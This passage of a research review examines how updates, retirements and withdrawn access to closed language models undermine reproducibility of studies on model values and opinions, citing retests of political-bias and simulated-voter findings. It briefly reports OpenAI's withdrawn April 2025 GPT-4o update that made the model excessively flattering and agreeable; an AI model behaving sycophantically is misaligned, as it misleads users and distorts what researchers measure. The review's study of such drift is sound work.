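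It should be possible to fill this gap. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) already audits biomedical research, tracking mentions of commercial and open-weight models month by month. Dunivin and Dong et al. have both published their data, so someone could count the papers on values and opinions separately. They would still have to read the papers to find out which models the authors tested and which they only used as tools.

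## What happens to a finding when a closed model changes or is retired?

A finding about a closed model may remain true of the version the researchers tested, but others can lose the means to check it. The provider may retire the model or change it without changing its name, or someone else, such as a government, may cut off access. Retirement is the easiest of these to count. By June 2026, about a third of the computational linguistics papers that used a closed model had used at least one version that no longer ran. Changes under the same name are harder to notice, and they can alter the results of an opinion survey within weeks.

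### The same survey in April, June and July 2023

One of the clearest examples comes from research on whether a language model can stand in for human survey respondents. In *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) describe telling GPT-3.5 to answer as an American voter of a given age, race, gender, education, income and party, and to rate 16 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They collected 20 sets of ratings for each of the 1,440 invented voters that these traits could produce. They ran this prompt in mid-April, mid-June and early July.

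Their code used the model name "gpt-3.5-turbo", which doesn't specify a dated version. On 25 June, OpenAI updated the default version that this name referred to. The April and June runs came before the update and the July run came after it, so comparing April with June gives some idea of how much the ratings varied without the update.

The June ratings were slightly less extreme than the April ones, but chance could explain the difference. The ratings changed much more in July, when the coldest ratings from April became warmer and the warmest became somewhat cooler. In July, 48 percent of ratings were higher than in April, 27 percent were lower, and about a quarter were unchanged. Some ratings differed by as much as 50 points.

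Most of the remaining agreement between April and July came from party. Invented Democrats still preferred Democrats, and invented Republicans still preferred Republicans. But within each party, the team found essentially no correlation between the two months. If a young, low-income Democrat gave warmer ratings than other Democrats in April, this did not predict warmer ratings in July. The team made this within-party comparison only for April and July, so some of the mismatch could be noise that was there before the update.

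The reruns also changed what the team published. In the April data, the gap between feelings towards Democrats and Republicans was about 6.5 times as large as among real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. This exaggeration was the main conclusion of their first analysis, but later runs supported it less consistently, so Bisbee and colleagues moved it from the main article to the supplement. They still found some exaggeration in every new sample except one, where they wrote the description in the first person ("I am a 35 year old...").

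The update therefore weakened the finding but did not overturn it. The article's main results come from a longer prompt, which the team ran in June 2023 to collect 30 answers for each of 7,530 real survey respondents. The comparison over time does not cover that dataset.

A team that ran the short prompt only in April could have published the 6.5 figure without knowing how fragile it was. Anyone who reran the published code in July would have got different ratings and might have suspected a mistake. They could have avoided this by requesting gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the March 2023 snapshot, which OpenAI served until September 2024.

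### Changed opinions, refusals and changes of format

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They requested each snapshot by date, so they knew which version they were testing.

One of their tests used 1,506 questions from OpinionQA, which Santurkar and colleagues had assembled from Pew polls. GPT-4 answered 97.6 percent of them in March but only 22.1 percent in June. For example, the March version predicted that the United States would become less important in the world. The June version replied that the question was subjective and that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions.

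GPT-3.5 still answered almost every question after the update, but 27 percent of its answers changed. Chen and colleagues ran each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice to see how much of this was chance. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8 percent of questions for the March version and 7.0 percent for the June version, so at least 20 of the 27 percentage points seem to come from the update.

The drop in GPT-4's response rate would also distort a measure of its political views. The June version answered only about 330 questions, and these may not be typical of the full set. If it mostly declined the divisive ones, a researcher who averaged the rest could conclude that GPT-4 had moved to the political centre, when it had only stopped answering those questions.

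Many people took the paper as evidence that GPT-4 was getting worse, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They distinguish a model's capability, or what it can do, from its behaviour, or what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model gets most of its capabilities from its first and most expensive stage of training. Developers then adjust its behaviour through fine-tuning, which is cheaper and done often. A change in behaviour between March and June is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show that the model lost an ability.

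In Chen and colleagues' code-writing test, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52 percent in March to 10 percent in June. But the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which made the submissions invalid. When the researchers removed the extra text, the programs proved to have improved, with the success rate rising from 52 percent in March to 70 percent in June.

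The prime number test is more disputed. The first version of the paper used only primes, and Narayanan and Kapoor found that GPT-4 was mostly guessing. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version "composite". They tried 500 composite numbers and concluded that all the snapshots were equally bad at the task. Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own and still measured a fall in GPT-4's accuracy, from 84 to 51 percent.

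The two teams chose their composite numbers differently, which may explain the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with any factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all composite numbers in their range. About half or more of these are even, and a model can recognise even numbers as composite without much arithmetic.

The distinction between capability and behaviour matters less for opinion surveys. A survey measures how a model answers questions, so a model that has started to refuse them has changed in that respect. Its users will also get these refusals. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that OpenAI employees acknowledged in July 2023 that when models are updated, "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse".

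A change in answer format can still distort a survey's results. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer yes or no inside square brackets, it complied 99.5 percent of the time in March and 0.5 percent in June, largely because the June version capitalised the word. A program that looked for "[yes]" and found "[Yes]" could record almost every answer as missing.

Bisbee and colleagues had this kind of problem in their June run. They asked GPT-3.5 for a table, and it often left out the column headings when answering as a Democrat or an independent, but much less often when answering as a Republican. Their program then mistook the first rating, which was for the Democratic Party, for a heading and discarded it, so they had to drop the Democratic Party ratings from the June data. Because the missing ratings depended on the persona's party, a team that didn't notice the formatting error could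 have mistaken its effect for a political result. Researchers can check for this only if they keep the model's full replies, not just the extracted numbers.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

Agreeableness is directly relevant to evaluations of values and opinions, since many of them present a statement and ask whether the model agrees. A more agreeable model might accept "taxes are too high" in one conversation and "taxes are too low" in another. If a questionnaire has more right-wing statements than left-wing ones, extra agreement would look like a move to the right. A sycophantic model might also tailor its answers to hints about the user's politics. It is unclear how much the April update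 would have shifted scores on any given questionnaire, but a researcher who surveyed ChatGPT that week could have measured a trait that was gone the next week.

Nobody outside OpenAI could easily recheck a finding about the 2025 version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew, because the dated snapshots in GPT-4o's main line are all from 2024. Readers could at least tell that a finding might come from that version if the paper recorded the model as "GPT-4o, accessed through ChatGPT, 27 April 2025", but not if it recorded only "GPT-4o, 2025".

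### Changes in newer models

Updates still alter political answers in 2026, though often by less than in the 2023 examples. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) put the same questions to chatbots twice a day for 30 days, from 13 September to 12 October. The study covered Mistral's chatbot, Google's Gemini Flash and three configurations of Anthropic's Claude, but no GPT model. Each chatbot scored, from -5 to +5, the long-term effects of 40 actions by American presidents, and judged 15 hypothetical reforms.

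For Gemini and Claude, two scores for the same action on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average. Scores 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points, though part of this increase comes from the order of the questions, which changed each day. Models from different companies usually differed by more than this even on the same day, by 0.67 to 0.88 points. Mistral's interface changed in the middle of the month, and its scores 25 days apart differed by about 1.0 point, more than the usual difference between companies' models.

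Vasilyev identified two other changes that users would have struggled to notice. Claude Sonnet 5 normally gave January 2026 as its knowledge cutoff, but on six days it gave August 2026, and its political judgements changed on exactly those days. Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral answers on five days in the week before Anthropic released its successor, Opus 5.5. The changes in Sonnet were easier to detect because Vasilyev had asked it for its knowledge cutoff every day, which few opinion surveys do.

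Two longer studies that Vasilyev summarises did include an American election or ChatGPT. Cen and colleagues (2025) queried twelve models almost daily during the 2024 election season. They found both gradual drift and sudden steps, and could match only some of the steps to known updates. Nogueira and colleagues (2026) questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude every week for 36 weeks and found more hedging and a small move to the right, which often coincided with a new release.

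*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same undated API name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. This result concerns conduct rather than survey answers, but it shows that relying on an undated name is still unsafe in research on newer models.

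These results are hard to compare because the studies use different questions and scales. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adds that earlier studies of drift, including the one by Kirgis and colleagues, don't report the smallest change their tests could detect. Without that figure, a finding of "no drift" may only mean that the test was too coarse to detect it. The repeat runs by Chen and colleagues are the closest earlier work came to such a check. Any survey of a hosted model could easily include one by asking every question twice on the same day.

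### How many papers depend on retired models

A shutdown is easier to establish than drift because providers publish retirement dates. Dong and colleagues matched the closed models in computational linguistics papers to the retirement records of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as of 24 June 2026.

| Papers using a closed model from the three companies | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20,575 | 100% |
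| At least one version deprecated or shut down | 14,723 | 71.6% |
| At least one version shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| Every such model shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% |

The 71.6 percent figure includes models that still ran in June, so it reflects the risk of future loss more than present loss. For the 7,067 papers in the next row, outsiders could no longer repeat at least one experiment through an official interface. Most of these papers had also used closed models that still worked. For the 1,348 papers in the last row, none of the closed models still worked, although some of these papers may also contain results from open-weight models that anyone can still run.

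The number of papers that used a since-deprecated model nearly tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026. A likely reason is that on 22 April 2026 OpenAI announced shutdown dates for several widely used models, including the last GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 snapshots still without a date.

Dong and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds because papers often don't specify which version they used. They found 56,359 mentions of closed models from the three companies. Only 14.0 percent of these give an exact snapshot, such as gpt-4-0613. About 58 percent use a name such as "GPT-4", which the team could match to a model line with known retirement dates. The team could not match the remaining 28 percent, often just "ChatGPT", to any dated version.

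A paper that says only "ChatGPT" adds nothing to the count of retired models, even if the version it used was retired years ago. The team could not match any closed model in 2,746 papers. These papers count as closed-model papers when the percentages are calculated, but they can never count as affected. The audit of retirements also leaves out every other commercial provider.

Matches based on a general name are less certain, and errors in them could make the figures too high or too low. By June 2026, for example, OpenAI had deprecated the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o but not the August one, and a paper that lists only "GPT-4o" could have used either. The figures are probably too low overall because many mentions have no match, but the exact percentages depend on how the team handled general names.

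### What has happened to the GPT models in values research

The same audit lists dates for individual models, some of which were available only briefly. The October and December 2026 dates are those OpenAI had scheduled when the team checked in July.

| Snapshot | Released | Shutdown | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | 4 January 2024 | 13 months |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 1 March 2023 | 13 September 2024 | 18 months |
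| gpt-4-0314 | 14 March 2023 | 26 March 2026 | 36 months |
| gpt-4-0613 | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 months |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 25 January 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 33 months |
| gpt-4.5-preview | 27 February 2025 | 14 July 2025 | 4.5 months |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |

Every GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 snapshot in the audit was due to be shut down by 23 October 2026. If OpenAI kept to that schedule, its standard API no longer serves any of them. This matters for research on values, which has relied on GPT-3.5 more than on any other model. The share of papers that used a model that has been shut down should now be well above the 34.3 percent recorded in June.

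OpenAI has kept some models available much longer than others. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 ran for more than three years, long enough for other teams to read a study and try to repeat it. The GPT-4.5 preview was available for less than five months, so a study of it could easily have been published after the model was shut down. Notice periods have also varied. OpenAI announced on 20 March 2023 that it would retire code-davinci-002, a model for writing code, and shut it down three days later.

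A finding about a closed model remains evidence of how that model behaved when it was tested, even after the model is retired. Suppose researchers recorded in 2023 that GPT-3.5 agreed with a statement about free markets. Others can reanalyse the answers if the researchers published them, but they can't ask the question again with the options in a different order, or check whether a small change in wording would have reversed the answer. This is a serious loss for the Political Compass studies, most of which did little testing of this kind while the models were available. A provider may keep a retired model's weights, but that doesn't help outsiders who can't query it.

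How much is lost when a model changes or is retired also depends on what a study is used to show. A historian of ChatGPT may only need a reliable record of its answers. Someone who cites the same study as evidence about today's chatbots needs to know whether the result holds for models people use now, which rerunning GPT-3.5 would not show.

### When researchers move on

Researchers can also stop using a model long before anyone shuts it down. Trišović defined a model's "lifespan" as the period when its yearly use in papers is at least half its peak. For each later year of release, the lifespan was 23 percent shorter on average, and the time a model took to reach its peak was 27 percent shorter. When the analysis included only models with at least four years of data, the time to peak was still shorter for each later release year, but by 18 percent, so the pace of the change is uncertain.

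Trišović found that release year matters more than openness for how long researchers keep using a model. However, 53 of the 55 models in the comparison by type had open weights, and two closed models are too few to show whether researchers keep using open-weight models for longer. The result supports the narrower conclusion that newer releases go out of use sooner, even among open-weight models.

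Researchers who lose interest in an open-weight model can return to it later, but they can't return to a GPT model once OpenAI shuts it down. This difference is more likely to matter when researchers use each model for a shorter time. By the time a reader finds a reason to question a paper, most researchers may have moved to other models, and the provider may have little commercial reason to keep the old one running.

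### When a government cuts off access

A government can also stop a provider from offering a model it wants to keep selling. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access returned on 1 July. Lawfare, a legal publication, describes the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

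The interruption lasted 19 days, so it did much less lasting damage to the research record than a shutdown would have. But its timing was unrelated to the models' age or Anthropic's retirement schedule. A team starting a 30-day survey of Fable 5 on 1 June would have collected answers for about eleven days before losing the rest of the month. After access returned, the team would also have needed to repeat some earlier questions before treating the two periods as one series, since a provider might change a model or its filters while the model is offline.

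A carefully chosen snapshot guards against updates, and a published retirement date lets researchers plan their last experiments, but neither helps when an order applies to the whole model. Dong and colleagues mention the suspension as an example of how hosted access depends on outside forces as well as the provider's decisions. Access can also depend on a researcher's nationality and location, because providers or governments may block a service in some countries but not others.

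Researchers who lose official access to a model may be tempted to use a reseller, and then they again may not know which model they are testing. The same model can be available from its developer, through a cloud company or through a service that passes requests on to many providers. Dong and colleagues warn that these routes can differ in version and default settings, and that some services serve a different model from the one they advertise. Two teams could both report a survey of "Fable 5" but have tested different systems. Papers rarely record which route was used, so later readers might be unable to tell.

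## What happened when researchers tried to repeat published studies?

The most direct test comes from software engineering rather than research on values. Angermeir and colleagues could rerun only five published studies of OpenAI models, and could not fully reproduce any of them. They had to exclude most of the other studies they considered because code or data was missing or broken, which open weights would not have fixed.

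Research on values and opinions seems to have no comparable audit. A few researchers have retested prominent claims about ChatGPT's politics and about simulated voters, and their results often differed a lot from the originals. But they mostly used other versions of the model, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the change of version.

### From 85 articles to five

Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 articles with language-model experiments from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used an OpenAI model, and 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete. Only five of the 18 would run. The team partly reproduced two of the five and failed to reproduce the other three. They never ran the remaining 80 studies, so those results were not tested.

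Missing materials were the main obstacle. Of the 85 articles, 35 supplied no code or data, and another 15 supplied materials too incomplete to reconstruct. Eight identified the model only by a label such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM", and only 29 reported the temperature.

Among the 18 promising studies, the usual problems were missing scripts, faulty code and unrecorded versions of software libraries, which publishing the model's weights would not have fixed. Retired models affected five of the 18, and Angermeir and colleagues identify retirement as the only obstacle specific to commercial models. They still ran parts of two of these five studies. The other three also had faulty code or depended on an outside interface that no longer worked, so the team might have been unable to repeat them anyway.

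The ACM gives an article a badge if reviewers judge its code and data reusable, but about half of the articles with the badge in the sample no longer met its requirements a year later.

Values researchers have left similar gaps. For example, many of the Political Compass articles omit settings and name models vaguely. A political questionnaire should still be easier to rebuild than a piece of research software, because it needs little more than a list of statements, a prompt and a scoring rule.

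### The five repeat attempts

A single rerun would prove little, so Angermeir and colleagues ran each study up to 30 times, or until they had spent $500 on it. They used these runs to estimate a range that should contain about 95 percent of results, and counted a published figure as likely to be reproducible if it fell within that range. API fees for all five studies totaled less than $600, so cost was not the main obstacle.

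| Task in the original study | Repetitions | Published results inside the range | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating programs between languages | 15 | 0 of 2 | not reproduced |
| Summarising code | 30 | none | not reproduced |
| Writing text-search patterns | 30 | 5 of 26 | not reproduced |
| Finding security flaws | 30 | about two thirds | partly reproduced |
| Sorting the entries in log files | 30 | 25 of 32 | partly reproduced |

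The largest gap was in the translation study. It reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9 percent of Python programs correctly, but the repeats scored between 45.6 and 55.3 percent. The study had not recorded which version of GPT-4 it used, so Angermeir and colleagues chose the June 2023 snapshot. They also had to assemble the software that runs the translated programs. Either step could have lowered the score, and so could the formatting marks that Chen and colleagues had found around the code this snapshot generated.

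The code-summary study tested a way of adding extra information to the prompt. Most of its experiments used code-davinci-002, which OpenAI had retired, so nobody could repeat them. The team reran the part that used GPT-3.5, again without knowing the original version. The method still slightly outperformed simpler prompts for Java, but it now did worse for Python and PHP, so a reader would take different practical advice from the study.

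When researchers repeated the study of text-search patterns, most figures changed but the broad trends stayed the same. For example, the model still did better when it had several attempts at each pattern. The original study used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and the repeat used a version from January 2024.

The two partial successes show a weakness in the criterion, which an unstable study can pass more easily than a stable one. In the security study, one measure of precision varied from 50 to 82 percent between runs with the same settings. The published figure of 75.2 percent fell inside this range, but so would many quite different figures. In the log-file study, results were so stable that a published score of 0.857 counted as a failure because the lowest repeat was 0.862. Some misses should happen by chance, but one would expect only one or two among 32 results, not seven.

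In four of the five cases, the team either knew it was using a different model version or could not tell whether it was. This problem comes partly from closed models and partly from record-keeping. The log-file study had specified a dated version, and the results of its repeat came closest to the originals. But Angermeir and colleagues found no feature that reliably went with success, and one would have been hard to find in only five studies.

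### Why there are few repeats in research on values

Researchers sometimes repeat their own work. Bisbee and colleagues reran their feeling-thermometer prompt, and *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) compares simulated participants from April 2024 with a second set from October. Researchers much less often rerun another team's published study of a model's values.

"Replication" can also mean repeating a human study with GPT. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) describes a replication of 154 psychological experiments in this sense. It tests whether GPT behaves like people, so it doesn't check an earlier finding about GPT.

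Other researchers reuse a method but switch to newer models and ask a new question. For instance, *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) builds on work in which Sun and colleagues used GPT-3.5. It uses GPT-4.1-mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1 to look for ways to stop simulated respondents giving overly respectable answers.

Nobody knows what share of published findings about model values would hold up if the studies were repeated. The few claims that researchers have retested are not typical because they are famous or controversial, and researchers are probably more likely to retest a result they doubt. A high failure rate among these claims would be weak evidence about the rest of the literature.

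Retests in other areas of research give some reason for concern. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) retested prompting techniques that earlier work had credited with improving models' reasoning, and found that nearly all of them made no significant difference. In linguistics, Korde and Resnik set out to update an earlier study of implied meaning with newer models. Their results differed from the published ones, and their paper, *On the Dangers of Naïve Replication*, examines why.

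### Retests of ChatGPT's politics

The clearest repeat of a political study is *Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT* (Fujimoto and Takemoto, 2023). David Rozado had given ChatGPT political tests, mainly using the version available on 9 January 2023, and found that it leaned left and libertarian. Fujimoto and Takemoto gave seven of the same tests to the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5. They ran each test 20 times and used the most common valid answer to each question.

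Fujimoto and Takemoto found a much weaker lean than Rozado had. On one test, Rozado's result was about 30 percent left-wing and 45 percent liberal, while theirs was 2.8 percent right-wing and 11.1 percent liberal. On another, Rozado's result was 75 percent left-wing and theirs was 16.9 percent. Only the Political Compass Test still showed a fairly clear left-libertarian position, at 30.0 percent left and 48.2 percent libertarian. Fujimoto and Takemoto point out that this test, unlike the others, has no neutral option.

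This matters because the March snapshot often chose "neither agree nor disagree" when it could. A test with that option would then place it near the centre, while the Political Compass would require it to agree or disagree. When the researchers gave one of the tests in Japanese, the same snapshot mostly agreed or disagreed, but its answers largely balanced out, so its overall lean stayed weak.

Fujimoto and Takemoto suggest that OpenAI's updates reduced the bias. They could not check this, because the January version was no longer accessible by 15 May. Without that version, nobody can rule out that their prompt or their way of combining 20 answers caused some of the change. They also left out several of Rozado's tests, in some cases because ChatGPT gave invalid answers to most of the questions.

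In August 2023, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a more critical retest in AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*. They asked ChatGPT the same 62 questions as *More human than human* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2023), which had reported political bias in ChatGPT. The press had covered that paper's finding that ChatGPT mostly agreed with Democrats. In the retest, GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 of the questions and answered only five directly. GPT-3.5 declined 33 and answered 24 directly.

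The model in Motoki and colleagues' original study never refused to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it was text-davinci-003, an older model that ChatGPT didn't use. The original study also used a different prompt, which probably explains much of the gap in refusals. When Narayanan and Kapoor made their models pick a multiple-choice option, both answered directly about 80 percent of the time. That is ten times GPT-4's rate with an open question.

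Colin Fraser's check was more damaging to the original claim. In one prompt, Motoki and colleagues asked the model for its own answer, then an average Democrat's, then an average Republican's. According to AI Snake Oil, Fraser found that when he put the Republican before the Democrat, the model's "own" opinions mostly matched the Republican's. If so, the result depended on the order of the questions, and repeating the study on a fixed version of the model would have reproduced the mistake.

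A successful reproduction would therefore not have shown that the claim was right. But a check like Fraser's needs a working model, and OpenAI has shut down text-davinci-003, so nobody can try further variations on it.

### A retest of simulated voters

The most systematic retest was of a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues, which more than 1,300 later works have cited. They used GPT-3 to simulate a group of survey respondents, often called a silicon sample. In one part of the study, they gave the model most of a real person's answers to the 2016 American National Election Studies survey and had it predict a missing one, such as the person's vote.

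They then used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), to measure how strongly each pair of answers, such as party and vote, went together. If the simulation works, pairs that are strongly linked among real people should also be strongly linked in the model's predictions. Across all pairs, the real and simulated values of Cramér's V correlated at 0.72, and the average difference between them was 0.05.

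In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) recalculated both figures from the original GPT-3 answers, which still existed. Cummins then repeated the prediction task for 500 of the roughly 2,400 respondents in 66 ways, varying the model, its settings, the prompt style and the amount of information about each person. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3; the original GPT-3 was not included.

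| Measure | Original GPT-3 data | Median of new versions | Range of new versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human pattern (higher is better) | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.23 to 0.84 |
| Average difference (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.19 |

These figures cover the 53 of 66 versions that produced enough usable answers. Some did better than the original on correlation, but none matched its average difference. In the other 13, models often refused to predict someone's age, gender or race. When Cummins left out those three traits, all 66 versions were usable and the correlations ranged even more widely, from 0.01 to 0.86.

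The highest correlation, 0.84, warrants some caution. It came from GPT-3.5 at a high temperature, and some versions produced complete answers for only a few respondents. Among versions with at least 100 complete respondents, correlations still ranged from 0.23 to 0.78, so small samples don't explain most of the spread.

The retest shows that Argyle and colleagues' encouraging result depends on choices that another competent researcher could easily have made differently, but not that they reported a wrong number. Newer models were not consistently better. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) also concludes that researchers should use simulated samples from current frontier models "only with great caution".

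A separate experiment by Cummins shows why a missing temperature setting can matter. Cummins used GPT-3.5 to simulate 85 people's answers to two questionnaires, one on racial preferences and one on whether people get what they deserve. The real people's scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.26. With all other settings unchanged, the simulated correlation was 0.24 at a temperature of 1, 0.00 at 0.5 and -0.18 at 1.5. Chance may account for some of the variation, since the sample was only 85 people, but a team that had to guess the temperature could reach the opposite conclusion from the original study.

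### Repeated labelling of political texts

Political scientists have done more repeat testing of models as research tools. In a 2024 working paper, *Replication for Language Models*, Barrie, Palmer and Spirling gave the same models the same text-labelling tasks over several months. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) reports that the labels varied enough to affect estimates based on them and the statistical significance of those estimates.

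Barrie, Palmer and Spirling also had crowd workers (people paid online for small tasks) repeat the labelling. The language models' labels varied more from round to round than the workers' did, except for those from a copy of Llama run on the researchers' own computers, which varied less. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera accept most of the diagnosis but object that the comparison is between several models and a single pool of workers. Labels from several separately recruited pools might have varied more.

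*Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. The researchers used models to score texts on six policy dimensions, including immigration and the environment. When they repeated the work three months later with the same models, the new scores correlated above 0.95 with the old ones. Results from DeepSeek, Llama and Gemma were also consistent with the originals.

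Both findings can be true because they are based on different measures of stability. A correlation shows whether texts keep roughly the same order, and it would stay perfect if every score moved one point to the left. That may be good enough for ranking parties on immigration, but not for studying whether the model itself leans left, because researchers would then want to detect that kind of shift.

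## What do open weights let researchers check, and what do they leave unsolved?

With an open-weight model, researchers can keep the exact model they tested, read the probability it gives each answer, examine its internal calculations and train it further. Closed services now offer little of this, although researchers can estimate the answer probabilities by asking the same question many times. Open weights don't show where a model's opinions came from, and they don't help others reproduce the scores if a closed GPT model assigned them.

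### Which conclusions need an open model

Michaelov and colleagues argue that whether a closed model is good enough for a study depends on what the researchers want to conclude. They group the difficulties into three problems. The first, which they call versioning, is that the model may be updated or shut down between runs. The second, credit assignment, is the difficulty of telling whether an answer comes from the language model or from another part of the service, such as hidden instructions or a filter. The third, information restriction, is that the service returns text but not the probabilities and calculations behind it.

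The table gives their verdicts, with invented examples from research on values.

| Kind of conclusion | Example | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | A chatbot endorsed a racist statement at least once | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation | Model X agrees with most left-wing statements | Only if the versioning problem is under control | Yes |
| Comparison | Model X is further left than model Y | Only if versioning and credit assignment are under control | Yes |
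| Explanation from behaviour | Instruction training moved model X to the left | Only if all three problems are under control | Yes |
| Explanation from internal workings | One component of model X makes it refuse questions about abortion | No | Sometimes, but it may also take training data or code |

Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that offers exact versions, lasting access to them and trustworthy assurances about both, so they consider closed models generally unsuitable for everything below the first row. This standard is strict, but it applies only to claims about more than the runs in the study.

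They also make an exception for research on how widely used products affect people. Someone who wants to know what ChatGPT tells voters has to test ChatGPT itself, including its hidden instructions and filters, because voters use it with those in place. The result would describe the product as a whole but wouldn't show which part produced the answers.

### Keeping the same model

Open weights solve the problem of changing model versions more completely than any other. A downloaded file doesn't change when the developer releases an update, so a researcher can ask the same model a reworded question five years later. The small models that most researchers use are cheap to store.

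Developers can still replace or remove weights they have released for download, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to note where and when they obtained a model and, if the licence allows, to keep a copy they can pass on. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) point out that companies own the main download sites, including Hugging Face. They suggest Zenodo, an archive run by the physics laboratory CERN, as a possible non-profit alternative.

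### From token probabilities to a survey result

Suppose a researcher asks an open-weight model a Pew question about how confident it is that international action will significantly reduce the effects of climate change. The model computes a score for every token that could come next, including the four answer labels. To turn the four labels' scores into shares, the researcher raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The scores below are invented.

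| Answer | Score | e to the power of the score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Very confident | 1.61 | 5.0 | 25% |
| B. Somewhat confident | 2.48 | 11.9 | 60% |
| C. Not too confident | 0.69 | 2.0 | 10% |
| D. Not at all confident | 0.00 | 1.0 | 5% |

The total is 19.9, so B's share is 11.9 divided by 19.9, or 60 percent. Adding the same amount to all four scores would leave the shares unchanged, so the calculation also works with log probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities), which APIs usually return.

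A researcher who can't see the probabilities can send the question 100 times and count the replies. If the true share of B is 60 percent, the standard error of the measured share is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100, which is about 0.05, or 5 percentage points. About 95 percent of such experiments would measure a share between 50 and 70 percent. The standard error falls to about 2.5 points with 400 replies and to 1 point with 2,400.

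Researchers can still measure the distribution of answers through a closed API, but doing so is more expensive. For the 1,498 questions in OpinionQA, collecting 100 replies each would take 149,800 requests instead of 1,498. A study that only needs an average over the whole questionnaire could use far fewer, because random errors on different questions partly cancel out. Rare answers are harder to recover. An answer with a true share of 1 percent has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in 100 replies.

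Sampling also gives the right shares only if the model stays the same throughout, each request starts a new conversation and the temperature is 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of B in the example would rise from 60 to 83 percent. If a provider doesn't let researchers set the temperature, they can still measure how the service answers but can't recover the model's own probabilities.

### What closed services still reveal

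OpenAI's newest models restrict both methods. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as it stood in October 2026, developers can request log probabilities or set a temperature only if they set the model's "reasoning effort" to "none", which turns off its reasoning before it answers. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, but GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the guide at the time, don't. Researchers can therefore sample Astra's answers but can't see its token probabilities or choose its temperature. They can do both with Luna, but only with reasoning turned off, and the model may then give different opinions than it does in the mode people normally use.

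Google offered log probabilities and then withdrew them for its newer models. Eric Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* that Google's cloud service would return the probability of the chosen token and its top alternatives. A user later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that requests to two Gemini 3 previews had suddenly begun to fail. Another user, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a mistake. The reply was that log probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models" and that this was intended. They still worked for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

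A provider can therefore end a line of research without shutting down any model. A team that had built its survey on Gemini's log probabilities would have had to switch to sampling partway through, and its earlier and later results would not be directly comparable.

APIs that return log probabilities usually return them only for the most probable tokens. If an answer such as "D" isn't among them, researchers know only that its probability is no higher than that of the least probable token listed. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and AI21's Jurassic-1 that gives the probability of whichever token a researcher chooses.

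### OpinionQA, a method built on token probabilities

Santurkar and colleagues couldn't always see the probability of every answer label in 2023, because OpenAI's API returned at most 100 log probabilities per request and AI21's at most 10. They gave a missing label the largest probability it could have had, which was either the smallest probability on the list or the total probability remaining for unlisted tokens, whichever was lower.

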